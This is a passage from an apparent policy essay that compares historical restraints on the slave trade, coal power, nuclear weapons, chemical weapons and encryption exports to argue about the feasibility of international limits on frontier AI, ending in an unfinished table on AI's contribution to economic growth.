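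Parliament did not knowingly accept all of this in 1807. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly, and planters could keep the people they had already enslaved, whom Parliament did not free until the 1830s. But Britain kept its ban after it became clear that other countries were not following. Slave traders shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The Royal Navy responded by increasing its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844.

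Some supporters of abolition expected from the start to lose business. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield told Parliament that they would probably lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway.

The price of sugar limited how much the British would pay to suppress the slave trade. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that favoured sugar from British colonies cost consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, which increased demand for sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s, traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record. Britain kept its ban and its naval patrols, but its consumers were helping to fund the slave trade by buying this sugar.

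### Why Britain accepted the cost

Kaufmann and Pape explain the policy mainly through domestic politics. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. They saw slavery as part of a wider corruption in English society, and many believed that God would punish the whole nation for it, which made material losses seem small by comparison.

The committed abolitionists never had a majority in the House of Commons. They could count on about 30 members, roughly as many as the planters and slave merchants had. But in 1791–92 they collected about 390,000 petition signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population. Fear of revolution after events in France then delayed them for more than a decade. By 1807, many conservatives saw abolition as a way to satisfy public opinion without giving more people the vote and so sharing power. Kaufmann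 and Pape call this bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a party adopts the cause of a committed moral minority to strengthen its own position.

The minority later became harder to ignore. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, while the gap between the two main parties was 4 to 16 percentage points in the elections from 1835 to 1857. A government that abandoned the campaign could easily lose power. One government fell in 1841 after proposing to remove the duties that kept out foreign sugar.

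Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols. The study found that politicians supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

By AI Impacts' strict standard, abolition is the strongest case of restraint so far, because nearly all the victims of the trade were foreigners. However, abolitionists who feared divine punishment believed the trade would harm them too. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that any society would accept such high costs purely to help people abroad.

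### The limits of the comparison

The slave trade was a practice, not a technology, and its harm was certain. Every voyage had victims, and campaigners could publish accounts of what happened to them. Supporters of AI limits want to prevent a predicted catastrophe, and many of the people who would lose money by preventing it do not believe the prediction.

Giving up the trade also did little to weaken Britain, which remained the leading industrial power even as its rivals gained sugar markets. Brazil was not going to overtake Britain by selling slave-grown sugar, so the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes was weak. A country that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued might lose much more than one market.

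Most importantly, Britain had the strongest navy after defeating the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, and it could use force against weaker countries that kept trading slaves. In 1850 British warships burned slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban within months. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* argues that accounts of this episode give British force too much credit and Brazil's own laws and actions too little. Force also failed against stronger countries, and Britain backed down when the United States resisted British searches in 1841 and 1858. Neither the United States nor China could expect to force the other to limit AI the way Britain imposed its policy on Brazil.

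American history also supports the objection more than British history does. American slave owners were far richer and more powerful than the British planters, and it took a civil war to end slavery there. The planters' weakness in Parliament may therefore explain British abolition just as well as the abolitionists' strength does.

### Britain's exit from coal

Coal has close substitutes, at least for generating electricity, so it is a better test of how restriction depends on alternatives. In 1920 it generated 97 per cent of Britain's electricity, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*. The table shows how its share fell after 1990.

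| Year | Coal's share of UK electricity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | Power companies were about to turn to gas |
| 2000 | 32% | Coal output had halved in ten years |
| 2012 | 39% | Coal's final decline began |
| 2015 | 22% | The government announced an end by 2025 |
| 2016 | 9% | The country had its first hour without coal power |
| 2017 | 7% | First full day without it |
| 2019 | 2% | First week |
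| 2020 | 1.8% | First month |
| 2023 | About 1% | Only one coal plant remained at the end of the year |
| 2024 | 0.6% (Great Britain only) | Ratcliffe-on-Soar, the last plant, closed on 30 September |
| 2025 | 0% | First full year without coal power since 1882 |

The figure for 2024 comes from the grid operator, in NESO's *Britain's Electricity Explained*.

In the 1990s gas was the main substitute for coal. New gas turbines were efficient, gas prices were falling, and European rules on acid rain made coal plants more expensive to run. The second decline depended on more deliberate policy. In 2009 the government ruled out new coal plants unless they captured their carbon emissions, and in 2013 it added a national charge to the European carbon price. Stricter limits on air pollution led the owners of many old plants to close them rather than pay for upgrades, and subsidies encouraged companies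 to build wind farms.

*The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024) identifies wind and solar power as the main replacements for coal after 2012. Their output rose from 21 terawatt-hours in 2012 to 96 in 2023, making up for slightly more than half of coal's fall of about 140 terawatt-hours. A 16 per cent fall in demand accounted for much of the rest. Gas output rose sharply in 2016 but had returned to its 2012 level by 2023. Demand fell partly because energy-intensive industries moved abroad, where their electricity may still come from coal, so Britain's dependence on coal may have ended less completely than these figures suggest.

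Gas was still the largest single source of British electricity in 2025, at 31.5 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK renewable power hits record high but gas generation also rises* (2026). Renewable output reached a record that year, and Britain imported a net 29.7 terawatt-hours of electricity.

As with leaded petrol, the size of the sacrifice depends on when it is measured. In 2015, when the government set a 2025 end date for coal power, coal still supplied more than a fifth of electricity. By 2021, when the government brought the date forward to October 2024, coal supplied about 2 per cent. The workers with the most to lose had also become a much smaller group long before the government decided to end coal power. Coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s but fewer than 50,000 by 1990.

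Britain used 948,000 tonnes of coal in 2025, down from a peak of 221 million in 1956, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

### Which countries promised to stop

In 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out coal plants that do not capture their emissions. In *Prospects for powering past coal*, Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) used the alliance's membership to check whether the countries that restrict a good are the ones that depend on it least.

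By 2019 the alliance had 30 countries and 22 regional governments as members, but together they had only 4.4 per cent of the world's coal capacity. Twenty-four members had no coal plants, and most of the others planned to close theirs at about the usual retirement age. Jewell and colleagues estimated that the pledges would prevent 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about 0.7 per cent of what the world's existing coal plants would otherwise emit.

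They then compared the 69 countries that got at least 1 per cent of their electricity from coal, including 14 members, and tested which of eleven characteristics predicted membership. The best simple model used only two, coal's share of electricity and an index of how open and free from corruption a government is. Members tended to rely less on coal for electricity and have better-functioning governments. They were also richer, and their coal plants had a median age of 33 years, compared with 12 in China and 14 in India.

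Jewell and colleagues concluded that countries joined when the cost was low and they could bear it. This is good evidence that restraint becomes rarer as the stakes rise, though it comes from only 14 members. Many of the countries' characteristics are also correlated, so it is hard to separate the effect of good government from that of wealth.

There were exceptions. The Netherlands promised that by 2030 it would close three plants that had opened only in 2015. Germany got 46 per cent of its electricity from coal, a larger share than any member did, and had already decided to give up nuclear power. A government commission nevertheless proposed ending coal power by 2038 at the latest, with €40 billion in aid for the affected regions.

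The alliance has since grown to more than 180 members, including businesses and other organisations, according to NewClimate Institute's *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (2026). Jewell and colleagues had identified Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia as the large coal users most likely to join, and at least three of these countries have joined. The United States, which had refused the Kyoto limits on greenhouse gases, joined in 2023, according to Sharing4Good. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to support coal mining and coal power, so the country's promise may have lasted less than two years.

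South Korea, which was not one of the five, joined in November 2025. It has the world's seventh-largest group of coal plants, and several are only a few years old, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance (2025). Coal's share of its electricity had already fallen from 42.5 per cent in 2015 to 30.5 per cent in 2024. This made the promise easier, but it was still costly.

These promises have not yet reduced the world's total coal use, which reached a record of about 8.8 billion tonnes in 2024. Alliance members Germany, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia have set target dates around 2040, a decade later than the alliance's goal for rich countries.

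### How quickly countries have given up fossil fuels

A promise to stop may be realistic for a small country but not for a large one. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, studied declines in coal, oil and gas power in 105 countries between 1960 and 2018. They measured how much each fuel's output fell over ten years, as a percentage of the country's total electricity supply.

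Nearly all the fastest declines were in small countries. Ten of the eleven falls of more than 30 per cent happened in countries that generated less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, about a seventh of what Britain generated in 2012. Britain's 30 per cent fall in coal between 2007 and 2017 was the fastest among countries producing between 100 and 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. In the United States, coal fell 19 per cent between 2008 and 2018, mostly because of a switch to cheap gas. Falls in other very large economies rarely exceeded 10 per cent.

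Growing demand also slows the replacement of old power stations, because new ones have to meet the extra demand first. Demand was flat or falling in Britain and other rich countries when they replaced coal with wind and solar power. Large countries with fast-growing demand sometimes replaced a fuel quickly, but mainly after the 1970s oil crises, when they feared for their supplies and switched from oil to coal, gas or nuclear power. Vinichenko and colleagues found that about half the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C would require coal power in Asia to fall faster than any fossil fuel had fallen in a comparable case.

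This record suggests that to restrict something central to its economy, a government needs time, a substitute that is already growing, or a threat that voters and officials take as seriously as they took the oil crises. Faster declines may still be possible, since solar panels and batteries became cheap only recently.

### Dependence and the willingness to restrict

Britain abolished its slave trade while the trade was thriving, but it stopped using coal power after years of reducing its need for it. Coal is the more typical case, and it fits the objection fairly well. But it also supports Drago's point about renewable energy, since Britain reduced its dependence on coal partly through policies that made coal more expensive and wind power cheaper.

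The slave trade is evidence against the strict claim that states give up only what is marginal or replaceable. The planters had no equally cheap source of labour, and Britain's loss was large compared with those in the other cases. But 4 per cent of national income is far less than the share of output that Barnett and colleagues expect to depend on AI.

Abolition also shows that an industry's size is a poor measure of its political power. The West Indian planters had little political power, and the other losses from abolition were spread across millions of consumers and taxpayers. Coal miners had far more political influence when there were hundreds of thousands of them, and no British government proposed ending coal power during that period.

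## Partial limits on nuclear weapons, chemicals and encryption

When a technology is too useful to ban, governments can still limit how much of it anyone owns, who may own it or what people may do with it. They have tried all three with nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues regard as the real test of whether humanity can control technology. They have also banned chemical weapons while keeping the chemical industry. In the 1990s the United States tried and failed to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad.

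### States that could build the bomb and did not

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Estimates of how many other countries could build them are poor. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* discusses an often-repeated claim that 35 to 40 countries could do so within several months. Greenpeace, in criticising nuclear power, attributed this figure to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Several months is surely too short for most of these countries, because few have plants that can make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. But rich countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada could almost certainly build one within a few years.

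Most of the countries able to build nuclear weapons went without them, in several cases for more than fifty years, and the weapons' unique power does not explain why. Unless these countries had a substitute, their record refutes the strict claim that states never forgo a central technology.

Many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons had a substitute for them. Germany and Japan rely on American protection. The ability to build a bomb can also deter an enemy to some extent, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. An enemy may fear that the country will arm itself if provoked, that it will retaliate later with weapons built during the war, or that it already has a bomb. Scholars disagree about how much security this provides, and the book takes a position between the sceptics and those who consider it an effective substitute for an arsenal.

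But having a substitute for nuclear weapons, such as American protection, does not fully explain which countries went without them. Britain and France had the same American protection as West Germany and built nuclear weapons anyway. Sweden belonged to no alliance, although its leaders privately hoped for American help in a war. It worked on a bomb for about twenty years and gave up in the late 1960s. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them in 1990 and 1991 and promised not to acquire any more. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and the Cold War was ending, so the bombs had lost much of their purpose.

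Ukraine's experience may discourage other governments from following these examples and giving up their weapons. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded twenty years later. The invasion may have this effect even though Ukraine never fully controlled the warheads and so gave up less than a working arsenal.

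The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

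The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have restricted the nuclear powers much more than the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did. An international body would have controlled the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead and refused, then tested a bomb three years later. The nuclear powers have never come as close to renouncing the technology since, so the objection is right on this point. The treaty is a precedent for persuading most countries not to acquire a weapon, but not for persuading the leading countries to stop.

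### What the arms treaties limited

From 1963 the nuclear powers also accepted limits on their own weapons, as the table shows.

| Agreement | What it limited | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | The number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States left in 2002 |
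| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range forces, at 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Never took effect |
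| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, at 1,550 each | Expired in February 2026 |

The early agreements did not restrict much of what the armed forces valued. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more than before. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop either side from developing new warheads. SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries put several on each.

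The INF Treaty went further and abolished a whole class of missile. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 of them, including some they had only recently deployed. They kept their long-range missiles, bombers and submarines, which could reach the same targets.

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the overwhelming majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s. Officials often credit arms control, but the recent end of the Cold War had also made the weapons less valuable to their owners. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without waiting for a treaty. The treaties added inspections and data exchanges, which made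 it safer for each side to keep reducing its long-range forces, but nobody knows how many warheads the two countries would have scrapped without them.

Most of the discarded warheads also added little, because a country that can already destroy its enemy has little use for a twenty-thousandth warhead. No nuclear power except the United States and Russia sees a need for more than a few hundred, according to Kristensen and colleagues. China has about 620 and France 370. States therefore gave up the warheads that mattered least and kept the power to destroy each other, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

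Supporters of arms control can reply that the limits were still worth having because they made the arms race cheaper and more predictable. An agreement can reduce the danger of a weapon without abolishing it, and the treaties did so, with interruptions, for about half a century. But a limit on superintelligence could not work the same way if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. The United States and Russia could each cheat by a few dozen warheads without changing the balance between them, but one secret training run might defeat the purpose of an AI treaty.

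The nuclear limits are now much weaker. President Trump rejected President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to New START's main limits while the two countries negotiated, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament. On 19 November 2026 the two presidents met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the three announced talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

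Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. The total including retired warheads still fell, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired ones. Just Security warns that the American-led order that discouraged other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons is collapsing. If more countries build them as American protection becomes less reliable, that will be evidence that they had gone without them because that protection was a substitute.

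Major powers had limited the leading weapon of their day before the nuclear age. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets, scrapped many ships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say that a main motive was to avoid an expensive arms race. The treaty had no inspections, perhaps because a battleship is too large to build in secret. Naval competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan, which wanted equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Battleships were still central to naval power when the treaty was signed, but it let each country keep a fleet of them.

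### Chemistry without chemical weapons

Chemistry is a general-purpose technology, and some of its everyday products are deadly. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A ban on poisonous chemicals would do enormous damage to industry, but a ban on only a short list of weapons would encourage chemists to invent new ones.

The early bans on chemical weapons were easy to get around. In 1899 states agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union said they would no longer be bound if an enemy used them first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans developing, making, owning and using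 chemical weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and has only the types and quantities that purpose requires. The definition therefore covers poisons invented after 1993. It also allows chlorine to be used for treating water while banning its use as a weapon.

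Inspectors can't easily tell what a chemical will be used for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists certain chemicals in three schedules, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses.

| Schedule | Examples | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may have no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
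| 2: useful for making weapons, with modest civilian uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Plants declare what they make or use, usually above one tonne a year, and inspectors visit the larger ones |
| 3: made in large quantities for industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than 200 |

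Each government collects these declarations from its companies and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors check them on site. Companies must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in that country, but no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

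Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. American chemical companies nevertheless supported the convention, partly because its members restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so the companies would have lost customers if the United States had refused to join. The industry also gave up almost nothing that it sold.

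Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, because the work was dangerous and people living near the sites objected to burning the chemicals. All the declared weapons have now been destroyed, while the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads.

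Scharre and Lamberth compare nuclear weapons with gas to show how much military value matters. Nuclear weapons kill more people and do more lasting damage, yet states have banned only gas. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that chemical weapons have some military use, because the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks and protective suits, which slow them down and make it harder to see, breathe and aim. They think most states refrain from using gas because of the suffering it causes and because an enemy might reply in kind.

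By the 1990s, the United States also had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons than it did in 1969, when President Nixon kept lethal chemicals for retaliation. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and American forces had accurate conventional bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore moderately good evidence that states will give up a weapon with some military use, but weak evidence about whether they would give up one that could decide a war.

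Several governments have broken the ban. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. The Syrian government handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and investigators later held its forces responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the government was attacking people who could not retaliate in kind. In 2018 a Russian nerve agent called Novichok poisoned a former spy and his daughter in the English town of Salisbury, and later killed a local woman. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Members added the Novichok family to Schedule 1 the following year, but the purpose rule had already made them illegal as weapons.

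These violations show that inspectors can miss hidden stocks and that a government may accept the risk of exposure. Other members have not rebuilt their arsenals in response. A few tonnes of sarin can kill many civilians but do not give a country a decisive advantage over a strong army, so other members can stay in the convention despite the cheating.

### Why the limits on encryption collapsed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments used it mainly for military and diplomatic messages until computers spread through business. The United States classed most encryption products as munitions and required a licence to export them. Americans could use any encryption within the country.

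The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the American government readily approved exports of software for general use only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible values. A French researcher broke a 40-bit key in 1995, using about 120 computers for eight days. A 56-bit key, the length in the government's standard for civilian data, has 65,536 times as many possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the controls, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. American firms could not freely sell software abroad with the 128-bit keys needed for security.

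In April 1993 the government offered a compromise called the Clipper Chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The chip would give telephone users strong encryption but allow the government to decrypt their calls. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies. With each call, the chip would send a coded field that identified the chip and contained the key for that call. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

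Barnett and colleagues describe this as a mandatory backdoor, but the government presented the chip as a voluntary standard. That was its main weakness, because few people wanted to buy a secure telephone to which the American government held the keys, and foreign customers had even less reason to. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could also evade the backdoor. The receiving chip checked the coded field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a computer could try random fields until one passed, giving the caller strong encryption that the police could not open. The government bought several thousand Clipper telephones, but the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

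The export controls failed for related reasons. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. Supporters also printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it back into computers. In another case, federal judges found that the controls violated the constitutional right to free speech, because programmers express ideas in code. By the end of the decade, companies in about 35 other countries were selling encryption products.

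Demand for encryption was also rising. Banks and online shops needed it to operate safely, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Some controls survived, such as those on sales to countries under sanctions. The collapse took nearly seven years from when the government announced the Clipper Chip, somewhat longer than the five that Barnett and colleagues give.

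The export limits on encryption had some effect while they lasted. Many foreign users of American web browsers had only weak encryption, which made it easier for the NSA to read their traffic. The limits also did unintended damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many modern websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

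Substitutes made restrictions on leaded petrol and CFCs easier to accept. Foreign encryption made American controls harder to accept, because buyers could get the same good from suppliers outside the restriction, leaving the American government with the drawbacks of the controls and few of the benefits. A single country that limited AI would have the same problem if developers elsewhere offered equally capable systems.

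### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps to explain why governments could inspect nuclear and chemical plants but have agreed on so little elsewhere. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which they call its integration.

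If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, a state can hide a weapons programme inside a civilian one, and other states need close inspections to catch it. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will see much more than the agreement covers, such as the weak points of other weapons or the secrets of commercial products. The problem is worst when a technology has both features, because states need intrusive inspections but cannot safely allow them.

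| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and, since about 1970, space technology: no new limits |

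Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some changed over time. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one moderately supported it and five were neutral.

The changes over time are the most persuasive evidence, because the same two rivals faced the same technology under different conditions. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in underground silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites also helped, but American intelligence analysts at the time gave more weight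 to the visible differences between the rockets.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit, when satellites were few and American officials thought they could recognise an armed one. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. The Soviets asked the Americans to count the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could expose sensitive information and create an unacceptable risk.

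One weakness in the evidence for the theory is that Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves. They also count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although states may not have wanted one. They deliberately leave out how valuable a weapon is. The Biological Weapons Convention exists even though it falls in the category where their theory makes agreement least likely. They treat its lack of inspections as support for the theory, but the American decision of 1969 suggests another explanation, that a state can do without inspections when it has little use for the weapon.

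Nuclear technology fits the theory well. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, so nobody can verify peaceful use from a satellite. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but not other kinds. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

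Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspections threatened few other military secrets. But the civilian chemical industry was large and competitive, which explains why companies fought over the terms of inspection more than over the ban itself.

Vaynman and Volpe left encryption out of their data because it supports weapons but is not one itself. It would rank among the worst cases for arms control on both of their measures, because the same program can protect a bank transfer or an order to a submarine, and both armies and businesses use it everywhere. But the American controls failed because software is so easy to copy, a factor Vaynman and Volpe do not consider separately. Inspections were not the cause, since there was no treaty to verify.

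### What this implies for limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI, too, to be among the hardest technologies to limit. The difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie in code that outsiders cannot see, and AI is becoming part of so many weapons and products that a state would hesitate to let a rival examine it. They conclude that limits on AI capabilities face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, since others can observe what a system does. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be acceptable when a drone strays over a border, but it would not work against a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

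Scharre and Lamberth are less pessimistic. They agree that states could not ban all military AI, and compare such a ban to renouncing industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. But states did try to regulate particular industrial products, such as submarines, aircraft and gas, and sometimes succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth think states may also be able to regulate particular uses of AI.

They find that simple and complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on how submarines and bombers could attack broke down in wartime, while the bans on gas and on blinding lasers have mostly held. Complicated rules have worked mainly in peacetime and between two countries, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties. A partial restraint on AI would need complicated rules, so it would have a better chance if only a few countries had to agree.

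The hardest problem they identify is that a country could pass an inspection and then change its software. They propose limiting things that are easier to see and harder to change. States worried about swarms of intelligent drones, for example, could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, because nobody could easily tell them apart from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a broader ban than the danger required so that they could verify it.

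Proposals to cap the computation used in training involve the same trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe describe the difficulty of distinguishing military AI from civilian AI, but a cap applies to both, so inspectors would need to know only how much computation a developer had used. Although a cap may therefore be the easiest limit on AI to verify, it may also be one of the most economically costly, because civilian users would lose the larger models too. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoided this loss by banning a purpose, as the laser protocol did, but a similar rule for AI would not stop developers from losing control of a system they had built for peaceful reasons.

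Inspectors would still have to enter data centres that also handle commercial and military work. Scharre and Lamberth hope for methods that could check software without revealing it, but these were not ready for use in a treaty when they wrote.

Several of the works that Hatz reviews compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. One, by Baker, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. Other works point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, that private companies lead the field, and that there has been no shared shock like the bombing of Hiroshima.

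Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful despite these differences because it gives researchers theories of deterrence and stability, lets them learn from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not make it a precedent for restriction. For example, negotiators can learn what to avoid from the failure of the Baruch Plan without gaining any reason to think that a better plan would succeed.

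Training a frontier AI model takes large numbers of scarce chips, much as building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Once trained, the model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it as easily as people copied the encryption program PGP, although running it at scale still takes a lot of hardware. Governments would therefore have a much better chance of preventing the training of a dangerous model than of recalling it after release.

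## How much economies and armies depend on frontier AI

As of late 2026, the economic gains forecast from frontier AI are much larger than its measured contribution to output. Judged by the gains that governments and investors expect, it may already be a central technology. But its current contribution is no larger than some losses that countries have accepted in the past.

### What AI adds to output now

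Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the first official estimate of US economic growth for July to September. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent, and business investment, excluding housing, at 12.7 per cent. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4 per cent, as companies filled new data centres with AI chips.

They bought most of those chips abroad. When a company buys a billion dollars' worth of chips from Taiwan, American investment and imports each rise by a billion. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output, so the purchase leaves American output unchanged. In the revised figures for that quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

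Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP growth depend heavily on the method. The investment firm Apollo gives the highest figure, in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adjusts for imports. Axios reports their first-quarter result in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who was President Barack Obama's chief economist, simulates how large the economy would have been without the boom. The table uses this simulation.

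| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | AI investment as a share of growth over three quarters | About 65% |
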